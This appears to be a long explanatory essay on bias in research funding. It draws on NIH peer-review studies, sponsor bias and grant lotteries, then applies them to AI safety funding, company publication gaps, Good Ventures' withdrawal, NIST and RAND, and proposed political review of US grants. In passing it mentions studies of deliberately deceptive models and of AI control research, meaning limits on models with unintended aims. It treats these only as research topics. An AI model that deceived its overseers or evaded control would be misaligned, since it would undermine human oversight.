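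Li's model helps explain how both can be true. A committee can fund a project of unknown value Q or spend the money elsewhere for a value of U. An unbiased reviewer recommends the project if she expects Q to exceed U. A reviewer from the project's field gets a personal benefit B from seeing it funded, so she recommends it if she expects Q to exceed U − B. She has lower standards for her own field, but she also knows more about Q.

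In an invented example, 120 projects have values spread evenly from 0 to 12 points, and the money for each project would produce 10 points if spent elsewhere. An insider knows every project's value exactly. An outsider can't tell the projects apart, so a committee that relies on the outsider funds none of them, because the average project is worth only 6 points.

| Reviewer | Projects recommended | Average value | Gain over spending elsewhere |
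|---|---|---|---|
| Insider without bias | 20 | 11 | 20 points |
| Insider with a bias of 1 point | 30 | 10.5 | 15 points |
| Insider with a bias of 2 points | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| Neutral outsider | 0 | – | 0 |

The committee loses a quarter of the possible gain by relying on the moderately biased insider, but it would lose all of it by replacing her with the outsider. Once her bias exceeds 2 points, the average project she recommends is worth less than 10 points, and the committee should ignore her. Real outsiders know more than this one, so committees lose less by removing insiders in practice.

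Li estimated how much the quality of NIH-funded research would fall if the agency treated related applicants as if they were unrelated. The estimate was 2 to 3 percent in the draft and around 3 percent in the published version, according to the American Economic Association's account, *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017). This is a small loss, and the published abstract says only that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias. A funder could reasonably accept the loss for the sake of fairness. Li also worries that a field that looks like a club will put off newcomers, a harm that citations to existing applicants cannot measure.

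### Closeness and novelty

Boudreau and colleagues found what looks like the opposite in a real grant competition that they ran as an experiment with a US medical school. They recruited 142 researchers and randomly assigned each one 15 of 150 short proposals, producing 2,130 pairs of evaluator and proposal. Evaluators didn't know who had written the proposals or about each other, and applicants didn't know who was judging them.

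Boudreau and colleagues found that evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. Differences in closeness accounted for up to 1.1 points on a 10-point scale. If the closest experts had done all the scoring, proposals would have moved by more than 30 places on average in the ranking of 150. The researchers think experts notice more faults in work they know well, and they found no sign that evaluators were protecting their own interests.

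The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. NIH reviewers knew whose application they were reading and could argue for it before a committee, while the medical school's evaluators scored anonymous ideas alone. An expert may well be hard on a stranger's idea in her field and still speak up for a colleague whose work she cites. Insiders therefore don't always favour their field or always judge it harshly.

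The experiment also found a penalty for originality. Scores rose as proposals became slightly more novel, but fell for the most novel ones. *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science*, which analyzed the same 2,130 pairs, found that a one-standard-deviation increase in novelty lowered a proposal's expected rank by 4.5 percentile points. Doubts about feasibility explained less than half of this drop.

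The evidence on novelty is weaker than the evidence on closeness because the experimenters could assign evaluators at random but couldn't vary a given proposal's novelty. They acknowledge that very novel projects might really have poorer prospects on average. A funder that wants rare successes might still choose to support such projects.

### Reviewers' taste or the funder's budget?

A dispute over race and research topics at NIH shows how easily an investigator can blame the wrong people. *Topic choice contributes to the lower rate of NIH awards* (Hoppe, Litovitz et al., 2019) covers 157,549 applications from 2011 to 2015. NIH funded 10.7 percent of those from Black scientists and 17.7 percent of those from white scientists. The researchers checked six points where the gap could arise, from the number of applications each scientist submitted to the final funding decision.

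The researchers found differences at three stages of the application process. Reviewers chose applications from Black scientists for discussion 76.6 percent as often as those from white scientists, and gave worse scores to the ones they discussed. The third difference was in the choice of topic. The researchers used software to sort the applications into 150 groups by their wording, and success rates ranged from 7.5 percent for a group about fertility and the ovary to 28.7 percent for one about smell. More than a third of Black scientists' applications fell into eight groups, six of which had below-average success rates. Many concerned health disparities or work with patients. Topic choice accounted for over 20 percent of the funding gap.

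This looked like agenda bias among reviewers, but Lauer, Doyle and colleagues (2021), in *Associations of topic-specific peer review outcomes and institute and center award rates*, reached a different conclusion from the same data. Michael Lauer, an NIH official, had also been one of the researchers on the 2019 study. NIH divides its money among 24 institutes and centres, which fund very different shares of the applications they receive. The new analysis covered 96,697 first-time applications. These are some of the institutes:

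| Institute | Applications from Black scientists | Applications funded |
|---|---|---|
| Eye | 0.7% | 15.5% |
| General Medical Sciences | 1.2% | 12.9% |
| Arthritis, Musculoskeletal and Skin Diseases | 1.1% | 6.1% |
| Child Health and Human Development | 3.1% | 6.2% |
| Minority Health and Health Disparities | 14.8% | 6.2% |

NIH reviewers discussed 47.2 percent of applications on the topics Black scientists most often chose and 45.8 percent of other applications, and scored the two groups almost equally. Yet NIH funded 8.2 percent of the first group and 8.8 percent of the second. Once Lauer and colleagues accounted for each institute's success rate, topic no longer made a measurable difference.

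The rebuttal removes most of the reason to suspect reviewers of bias against certain topics, but it doesn't rule out bias at NIH as a whole. Each institute's budget is also a choice, and a low budget can hold back a subject even if every reviewer is fair to it. Accounting for the institutes' success rates also left most of the racial gap unexplained, reducing the estimated effect of an applicant's race by only 14 percent.

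### Judging the person or the project

*Gender inequities in medical research funding is driving an exodus of women* cites a meta-analysis of 21 studies in which men were 7 percent more successful than women in winning grants and fellowships. Such averages don't show whether reviewers rated the women lower as researchers or rated their projects lower. *Gender and other potential biases in peer review*, a study of 38,250 reviews for Switzerland's national science funder, found that women received lower scores, partly because fewer of them applied from the highly rated fields and institutions.

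A clearer test came in 2014, when Canada's national health research funder divided applications between two new programmes. Reviewers were asked to focus on the proposed research in the first, and to judge the researcher as well in the second. Holly Witteman and colleagues (2019) found that women's success rate was 0.9 percentage points lower than men's in the first programme and about 4 points lower in the second. Scientists chose which programme to enter, so this was not a true experiment. Still, a Dutch study found a similar pattern, with men rated higher than women for the quality of the researcher but not for the quality of the proposal.

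An experiment at NIH's first stage of review found less bias. For *Little race or gender bias in an experiment of initial review* (2019), Forscher, Cox and colleagues replaced the names on 48 real proposals with invented ones that suggested a white man, a white woman, a Black man or a Black woman. According to The Scientist's *Study finds no race or gender bias in grant peer review*, the researchers sent the proposals to several hundred experts and told them not to look up the references, which could have revealed the real applicant.

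This is good evidence that a name alone changes little when a reviewer reads a stranger's proposal. But in practice reviewers often know the applicants, whose reputation, employer and friends may matter more than their names. Patricia Devine, one of the researchers, said that this stage might not be where the bias appears.

### When a sponsor has a stake in the answer

A company that sells the product under study has a more obvious interest in the results than a reviewer does. A 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that studies of drugs and medical devices reported favourable results and conclusions more often when the manufacturer sponsored them. Standard checks of study quality did not explain the difference.

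Sponsors can produce this pattern without anyone falsifying data. Suppose ten questions about a drug are worth studying, and honest trials would favour the drug on five. If the manufacturer correctly guesses which five, and pays for trials of those and one other, five of its six trials will be favourable. A reader who checked each trial separately would find nothing wrong, because the bias comes from the four questions the manufacturer didn't fund.

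### Lotteries, blinding and other remedies

Some scientists want funders to reject clearly deficient proposals and choose among the rest by lottery. New Zealand's Health Research Council has done this for its small Explorer grants, and most applicants who answered a survey accepted the method. No trial appears to have established whether lotteries lead to better or worse discoveries.

The NIH figures suggest that a lottery near the cutoff would make selection only slightly less accurate. If the higher-scored of two projects is the better one 54 times in 100, drawing lots would pick the better one 50 times, only four fewer. A lottery would also save reviewers' time and stop them from favouring anyone at that stage, though they could still do so earlier, when deciding which proposals enter the draw. If 50 equally good proposals arrive in each of two fields, and reviewers let 40 from one field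 and 20 from the other into the draw, the first field will on average win twice as many grants.

Blinded review hides the applicant's name, which should help if reviewers favour friends or famous people, but not if they dislike certain ideas. The medical school's evaluators penalised novel proposals without knowing who had written them. Boudreau and colleagues also warn that adding evaluators would not solve this. If most evaluators misunderstand unusual ideas in the same way, averaging their scores will reproduce the error more reliably. The S-process partly avoids this problem because one enthusiastic recommender can fund a project, but that person may also favour particular applicants.

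Training reviewers has had disappointing results so far. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* describes a randomised trial in which reviewers received feedback on their scoring. Hesselberg and colleagues report that the reliability of 0.29 at one Norwegian funder was measured after an attempt to raise agreement among reviewers. They expect clearer criteria and more structured forms to help more than changing reviewers' behaviour, but only a little.

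Publishing scores seems to be the least tested remedy. In the years Li studied, NIH did not publish its scores, and it destroyed individual reviewers' scores after each meeting. Public scores would let outsiders look for patterns, but might make reviewers less frank. A funder could avoid that by giving researchers the scores without the reviewers' names, as the Norwegian funders did for Hesselberg and colleagues' study.

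### How far does this apply to AI safety?

The NIH percentages should not be applied directly to AI safety funders. An NIH committee has dozens of members, which dilutes any one person's favouritism, but a typical grant at Coefficient Giving needs only two people's support. If each person's judgement were as unreliable as a single Norwegian reviewer's, the average of the two would have a reliability of 0.45. They may do better because they can interview applicants and investigate projects for weeks, but there are no published data on whether they do.

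Li's trade-off probably applies more strongly in a small field. Few people can judge a technical proposal about deceptive AI systems, and many of them have worked with the applicants. Excluding everyone with a connection could leave a funder with evaluators who know very little. A better first step would be for the funder to let insiders advise, record their connections to applicants, and give the final decision to someone who has none. This would keep the information that insiders have, though NIH's experience does not establish that it works.

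Small funders also make too few decisions for outsiders to detect anything but a very large bias. Suppose two research areas each send a funder 50 equally good proposals, and it accepts 30 percent from one and 20 percent from the other. The 90 percent margin of error on that 10-point gap is about 14 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 proposals in each area, the margin would be about 3 points and the same gap would be convincing. Several funders would have to pool their records to get close to that many proposals.

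Research managers inside AI companies are even harder to study. Boudreau and colleagues meant their findings to apply to companies as well as universities, since both choose among uncertain projects, and a manager may well be as wary of unfamiliar ideas as a medical professor. But a manager can't judge requests blind when they come from people she works with every day. Many requests are made in conversation and leave no record, and some researchers, like Andrew Dai at Google, never ask. A company also has no obvious equivalent of the citations Li used, because it keeps much of its research secret.

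The dispute between Hoppe and Lauer is probably the most relevant to companies. If a safety team rarely gets the chips it asks for, the manager who refuses may be treating every request alike because executives set the whole team's budget too low. An investigator who examined only the manager's decisions would find no bias, so the study would also have to cover how executives divide compute between teams.

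## Is there evidence of agenda or viewpoint bias in AI research funding?

Critics say that AI companies neglect research that could embarrass them, that a few wealthy donors decide which AI risks count, and that US political appointees will block work they dislike. Some evidence supports each complaint. But nobody appears to have studied rejected AI research proposals as Li did for medical research, so no published data show that a funder turned down better work because of its topic or the applicant's opinions.

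The table lists a case as a declared priority if the funder announced what it would support, and as an undisclosed criterion if outsiders can't tell which rule determined the outcome. None of the cases qualifies as bias shown by data.

| Case | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's favoured research areas | Declared priority | It published the list before researchers applied |
| Subjects missing from AI companies' papers | Undisclosed criterion | Companies don't publish how they choose or withhold studies |
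| OpenAI's economic research | Undisclosed criterion, alleged | Former staff describe limits on publishing, but nobody has counted the withheld studies |
| Good Ventures' withdrawal from some causes | Declared priority, with an undisclosed criterion | It announced the change, but outsiders can't check what its leaders care about |
| Safety funders' focus on catastrophic risk | Mostly declared priority | Many of them openly put this risk first |
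| NIST's planned work with RAND | Undisclosed criterion | Lawmakers said NIST had announced no competition |
| Political review of US grants | Declared priority, with vague criteria | The proposed rule favours the president's policies but leaves appointees to interpret them |

### Subjects that company papers neglect

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with papers from six American universities. They used keywords and a language model to search 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, and classified 1,178 as safety or reliability research. The companies' safety research increasingly focused on aligning models and testing them before release, with less work on bias in models already in use.

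They also searched all the titles and abstracts for words related to eight high-risk subjects, such as medicine and misinformation. If half of a paper's authors worked at OpenAI, they credited OpenAI with half a paper. By this count, 67 company papers covered the high-risk subjects, or 4 percent of all the companies' generative AI papers, compared with 217 university papers, or 6 percent. These counts include papers that weren't safety research. Only 26 percent of the papers on medicine, for example, were safety research.

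The gap between 4 and 6 percent does not show the large differences between subjects, which are easier to see with the counts expressed as papers per 1,000.

| Subject | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 5.9 | 14.8 |
| Misinformation | 5.2 | 14.8 |
| Finance | 5.9 | 10.1 |
| Hallucinations and other errors | 15.7 | 7.8 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Behaviour, such as persuading or flattering users | 3.9 | 4.5 |
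| Advertising and hiring | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Copyright | 1.3 | 0.8 |

Companies wrote about hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) at twice the universities' rate, which suggests that they don't simply avoid embarrassing subjects. A company that reduces hallucinations gets a better product, so commercial interest can encourage research on a flaw as well as discourage it. Several of the universities have medical schools, which probably explains part of the gap in medicine. The gap in misinformation research is harder to explain. At the universities' rate, the companies would have published about 23 papers on it instead of 8.

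Keyword searches also miss relevant work. A study of people who become emotionally dependent on a chatbot would not count unless its title or abstract used "addictive" or another listed word. Strauss and colleagues blame the gaps on commercial incentives and on an ideology that puts the risk of human extinction first. Both may well play a part, but their study has no records of how companies chose their projects. They also found that safety and reliability made up 16 percent of the companies' papers and 12 percent of the universities', so the companies did not neglect safety as a whole.

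In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) looked more closely at what companies gain from each kind of safety research. They found 80 relevant papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-nine percent were about improving human feedback, which also makes chatbots more helpful, and 24 percent were about interpretability. One paper studied models deliberately built to show deception or other bad behaviour. None covered the safety of interacting AI systems, and none covered control, which tries to limit the harm a model can do even if it has aims its developer didn't intend.

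For each topic, Delaney and colleagues asked whether research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation, or make its products more useful. They expected these incentives to remain weak for research on deliberately misbehaving models, interactions between AI systems, and designs that are safe from the start. They didn't predict this for control, and OpenAI expanded its monitoring of models after the Hugging Face incident. Companies may neglect a safety topic until they have a business reason to work on it. This would explain the gaps even if companies aren't hostile to these topics, but it would still leave some important questions to outside funders.

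### Social media research as a comparison

The clearest numerical evidence that industry money is associated with certain topics comes from research on social media. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that 49 percent of published research in the area had ties to industry. If those ties were unrelated to topic, about half of the papers on each topic would have them. Papers on mental health, social networks and political behaviour were close to that share. Industry ties were more common than expected in research on why people share misinformation, but few papers on how the platforms work had them.

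This pattern suits the platforms, because a study of people who share false headlines looks for the problem in users' behaviour, while a study of how a platform works might find that the company is causing harm. But the data can't show that companies refused to fund studies of how platforms work. Researchers who distrust a platform may be less willing to take its money, and those who study its workings may never have applied.

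Ties to companies are common in AI research too. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) found a conflict of interest in a third of peer-reviewed papers on natural language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots. The paper doesn't treat these conflicts as harmful in themselves, which is sensible because many researchers couldn't do the work without a company's money or computing power.

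Company research also has an outsized influence on other researchers. In the sample that Strauss and colleagues collected, company papers received an average of 78 citations, compared with 22 for university papers. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that papers funded by large technology companies are also more insular and favour recent work. If commercial interest affects which questions companies study, the effect could spread well beyond their own papers.

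### Findings that stay inside the company

A company can also influence the evidence by choosing which finished studies to publish. If it published only the safety methods that worked, readers would get too favourable an impression, even if every paper were accurate. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) notes that outsiders can hardly detect this without the company's internal records.

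Former employees have accused OpenAI of something similar in its research on how AI affects the economy. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, citing WIRED, reports that the economist Tom Cunningham left in September 2025 after growing frustrated with limits on what he could publish. In a farewell message to colleagues, he reportedly wrote that the team was torn between serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". Anonymous sources said that at least one other team member had left.

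Cunningham had direct knowledge of the work. *Tom Cunningham*, a staff page at his new employer, METR, confirms that he was on OpenAI's Economic Research team and co-authored research on how people use ChatGPT. But his message is known publicly only through unnamed sources, and it describes a conflict between two roles but does not establish that OpenAI suppressed a particular result. OpenAI could also fairly argue that a company may decide what its own economists publish, but readers need to know that it makes such decisions before they treat its papers as independent evidence about jobs.

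Miles Brundage, in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, gave a milder account of his own departure in 2024. He wanted more independence and "more freedom to publish", but he also called OpenAI an exciting place for many kinds of work. The two departures suggest that OpenAI's approval process discouraged some researchers. They provide little evidence about whether it blocked unfavourable findings more often than favourable ones, which a claim of bias would require.

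OpenAI's public statements are even weaker evidence of bias. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) found that they moved toward safety, risk and compliance and away from broader ethical questions. But a company can change its language without reallocating researchers or compute, and the study recommends comparing such statements with technical practice.

Company ties can also go undisclosed in arguments about policy. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that an article on AI policy didn't disclose the for-profit affiliations of five of its seventeen authors. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had founded AI companies. Their arguments could still be right, but a legislator who knew about these ties would probably have read them differently.

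### Good Ventures' withdrawal

In 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, stopped funding several smaller causes it had supported through Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. The cuts came to less than 5 percent of its yearly grantmaking. Good Ventures said it had taken on too many causes and wanted to concentrate on those "on which our leaders feel more bought in". It also said that Open Philanthropy's staff had not made the decision, and that the decision didn't reflect the value of the grantees' work.

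Some grantees lost a major source of money. *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the foundation had supported much of the recent work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. Another funder agreed to sustain the insect work through 2026, but other projects had no secure funding. The writer also thought Rethink Priorities had lost significant money for research on digital sentience (whether AI systems could have experiences), but called this estimate speculative.

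Good Ventures was unusually frank in saying that it dropped these causes for reasons other than lack of merit, which would fit agenda bias. It announced the change, so future applicants could look elsewhere, but researchers can't predict which subjects a donor's leaders will be enthusiastic about next year. A group with unpopular opinions that lost its grant might suspect that the donors disliked its views, and the phrase "bought in" is too vague to confirm or rule that out.

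The withdrawal mattered because so much money came from one source. *An update from Good Ventures*, which comments on the decision from Open Philanthropy's side, said half-jokingly that nobody else on the planet gave as much to the writer's favourite causes as Moskovitz did. It also said the decision had sped up plans to work with other donors. Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* reports a "surprising degree of early success" in this effort.

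Having more donors would protect grantees if Good Ventures changed its mind again, but it would do much less to reduce agenda bias, because Coefficient's staff would still direct most of the new money.

### Present harms and catastrophic risk

Researchers who study discrimination and other harms AI already causes complain that political influence and money have moved attention from those harms toward existential threats. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), which makes this argument, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. The share about AI safety rose from 0.5 to 6.4 percent, overtaking the share about AI ethics, which ended at 6.0 percent. Only 11 percent of the safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 percent of the ethics papers.

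The last comparison is less striking than it looks because Silva defined ethics research as work on the harms AI causes to people and groups, so such research was bound to mention those harms more often. Silva therefore included a test that doesn't depend on these definitions. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only 3 described racial harm in the language of safety, even though some of the papers studied harm from safety measures, such as toxicity filters that treat speakers of African American English unfairly.

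Safety research grew at these conferences without shrinking ethics research. The number of ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213, and their share of all papers stayed roughly steady. Catastrophic risk received little attention. Control, deception, tests for dangerous capabilities and biological risk together accounted for 28 of the 2,182 safety papers. People concerned about human extinction could therefore object to these figures almost as much as people concerned about discrimination.

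The study has no data on grants, so its publication counts can't show where the money went. But safety funders are open about prioritizing catastrophic risk, and defenders of that priority have publicly explained their reasons. Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, has argued that other problems will stop mattering if everyone is dead. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has called the possibility that AI replaces humans a more serious threat than bias and discrimination.

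Their argument is strongest if the chance of extinction is substantial and research can reduce it. Someone who thinks the chance is tiny, or that nobody yet knows how to do useful research on it, could reasonably focus on preventing harms that researchers have already measured. A funder can take either side of this disagreement about priorities without bias, as long as it doesn't reject good proposals because of the applicant's opinions.

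Researchers who study AI's present harms also have their own funders. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation supported the study by Strauss and colleagues, which criticises the focus on existential risk. Coefficient's large share of AI safety funding therefore doesn't give it the same power over all research on AI and society.

### NIST and RAND

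In late 2023 the US government was setting up an AI Safety Institute within NIST, its standards agency, and planned to fund outside research. On 14 December, leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to NIST's director about how the agency would choose recipients. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), from the office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, lists three Democrats and three Republicans as signatories. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023) reports that the lawmakers asked for details of the institute's funding methods and oversight.

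The expected partner was RAND, a large research organisation. *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, a reposted Politico report, describes RAND as having ties to technology billionaires, the AI industry and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The lawmakers criticised NIST for not announcing a competition for the grants. They also complained that outside AI safety groups often "hide behind secrecy", and wanted NIST to hold those groups to the usual scientific standards.

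RAND had also played an important advisory role in President Biden's executive order on AI, according to DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023). An opponent of AI regulation could see this as the same group helping write the policy and then receiving money to study it. A supporter could answer that few organisations knew enough about AI and national security to do either job. An open competition would have helped settle the question by showing who else wanted the work and how good their proposals were.

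NIST replied that it was exploring a competitive process and had made no decisions, according to *Congress Warns Science Agency Over AI Grant To Techlinked Think Tank* (2023), another copy of the report. NIST's spokesperson did not say whether officials had told committee staff in November that the agency planned to work with RAND. It is unclear whether RAND ever received an award. By February 2025, the institute's staff were bracing for layoffs under the Trump administration, according to Axios' *Congress pumps the brakes on AI policy work* (2025).

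The letter is good evidence that lawmakers from both parties thought the process was too opaque, but not that NIST preferred RAND for its opinions, because NIST may have had no other proposals to compare.

### Political appointees and federal grants

The Trump administration wants political appointees to decide which research gets federal money. An executive order of 7 August 2025 gave them a role in reviewing grants, and on 29 May 2026 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed a detailed rule to carry it out. Taylor reports in *White House seeks broad authority over federal grants* that appointees would review every discretionary award before an agency issued it. Agencies could still ask scientists to review proposals, but appointees would have to use their own judgement rather than routinely defer to the scientists' advice.

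An appointee could block an award for promoting "anti-American values" or for failing to "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities". Awards could not support diversity, equity and inclusion or "gender ideology". Agencies could end a grant at any time if it no longer matched their priorities. Applicants would have to pass a risk assessment covering their memberships and affiliations.

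These rules could affect AI research directly, since the National Science Foundation (NSF) funds much of it. The ban on certain subjects is a declared priority, but appointees could easily disagree about which studies it covers. One might decide that a study of racial bias in a hiring model promotes diversity and inclusion, while another might approve it because it tests whether a product works. The phrase "anti-American values" is even vaguer. Considering applicants' affiliations also goes beyond choosing topics, and could let appointees favour people who share their opinions.

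Supporters think the rule would remove bias from federal grantmaking. Glock (2026), in *Comment Letter to OMB Director Vought on Proposed Revisions*, writes for the Manhattan Institute that federal grants have often served ideological ends that neither Congress nor the public wanted. If agencies did favour applicants for their politics, that was a problem. But letting appointees with open political priorities overrule reviewers seems likely to replace one preference with another. An agency could instead publish its criteria and have an outside reviewer check a sample of its decisions.

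Scientists have mostly objected. Writing for a federation of biology societies in *White House Issues Executive Order on Oversight of Federal Grants*, Seger (2025) called the order an attempt to subvert peer review. According to Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026), the proposed rule drew almost half a million responses, and opponents threatened to sue.

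Congress has delayed the rule with a spending law, signed in September, that bars OMB from finalising it or a similar one through 11 December 2026, according to Legal 500's *Preparing For The Next Phase Of Uniform Guidance* (2026). OMB is still pursuing the rule. It announced consultations with tribal governments for early November and said it would consider their comments before taking final action, according to Legal 500's *Tribes* (2026).

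The administration has already ended many grants without the proposed rule. Michigan Public's *Michigan scientists concerned about proposed rule to politically control research funding* (2026) reports that in 2025 NIH terminated six grants held by Katie Edwards, a social work professor who studies violence and suicide prevention. A federal judge ruled that the NIH directives and the resulting terminations were illegal and ordered NIH to restore 800 grants, including hers, but litigation continues. These cases show that a change in political priorities can quickly stop research, though they concern health and social science, not AI safety.

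Whether political officials already influence NSF awards is disputed. House Science Committee Democrats' *Letter to Dir. Kratsios on OSTP Initiative* (2026) accuses the White House science office of absorbing hundreds of millions of dollars that Congress had given NSF. The letter quotes Representative George Whitesides recalling testimony by Michael Kratsios, the office's director, that its political officials had not reviewed NSF grant approvals. The letter comes from the opposing party, so its accusations need support from NSF records.

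The administration has also considered using AI to check grants against the president's agenda. FedScoop reports that OMB director Russell Vought told Congress that such a tool would assist officials, not replace them, and that no such tool had flagged any grants. Representative Marie Gluesenkamp Perez objected that an AI system isn't accountable to Congress and may be impossible to audit. An automated check could be easier to test than an appointee, because an auditor can submit the same proposal twice with one detail changed, but the government would have to allow the test.

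### Four explanations for a lopsided portfolio

A funder may support few studies on a subject because it announced other priorities, because few good proposals arrived, because its evaluators know other fields better, or because the results could hurt its business. In a company the lopsidedness can arise at several stages:

papers published = proposals × share approved × share of finished studies published

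Suppose a company publishes eight papers on misinformation in five years. The table gives three invented histories with the same result.

| History | Proposals | Approved | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few researchers propose the subject | 20 | 10 | 8 |
| Managers refuse most requests | 40 | 10 | 8 |
| The company withholds most results | 40 | 20 | 8 |

Only the third company has withheld an unusual share of its findings, and outsiders can't identify it by counting papers. They would need the company's own list of proposals, refused compute requests and unpublished studies. They would also need a staff survey to find ideas that nobody formally proposed, such as Andrew Dai's.

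Other records could help to separate the four explanations.

| Explanation | Expected pattern | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Stated strategy | The portfolio changes after the announcement and matches it | Dated criteria, and applications from before and after |
| Few good proposals | Equally good proposals do equally well in every subject | All applications, with scores from outside reviewers |
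| Shared expertise | Evaluators favour their own field, but also predict its results better | Evaluators' fields and ties, their scores, and later results |
| Commercial interest | Studies that could hurt the product do worse than equally good ones that couldn't | Refused compute requests and decisions about publication |

An interpretability expert at a foundation might favour her own field both because she understands it and because a former colleague has applied. A record of her ties would let an outsider check whether she supports former colleagues more often than strangers whose proposals have similar scores.

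Viewpoint bias needs a different test, because applicants who doubt catastrophic risk may also propose different research. A group of funders could ask reviewers to judge the same proposals with different introductions, one from an applicant who thinks AI will probably cause a catastrophe and one from someone who doubts this. If reviewers approved about a quarter of the proposals, 100 independent reviews of each version would measure the difference in approval rates with a 90 percent margin of error of about 10 percentage points. That is enough to detect a strong preference but not a slight one.

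Political review of US grants would be easier to study than any private funder's decisions. If OMB's rule takes effect, scientists will still score proposals as advice, and appointees will decide separately on the same proposals. If an agency published both the scores and the decisions, without applicants' names if necessary, anyone could see how often appointees blocked highly rated research and which subjects it covered.
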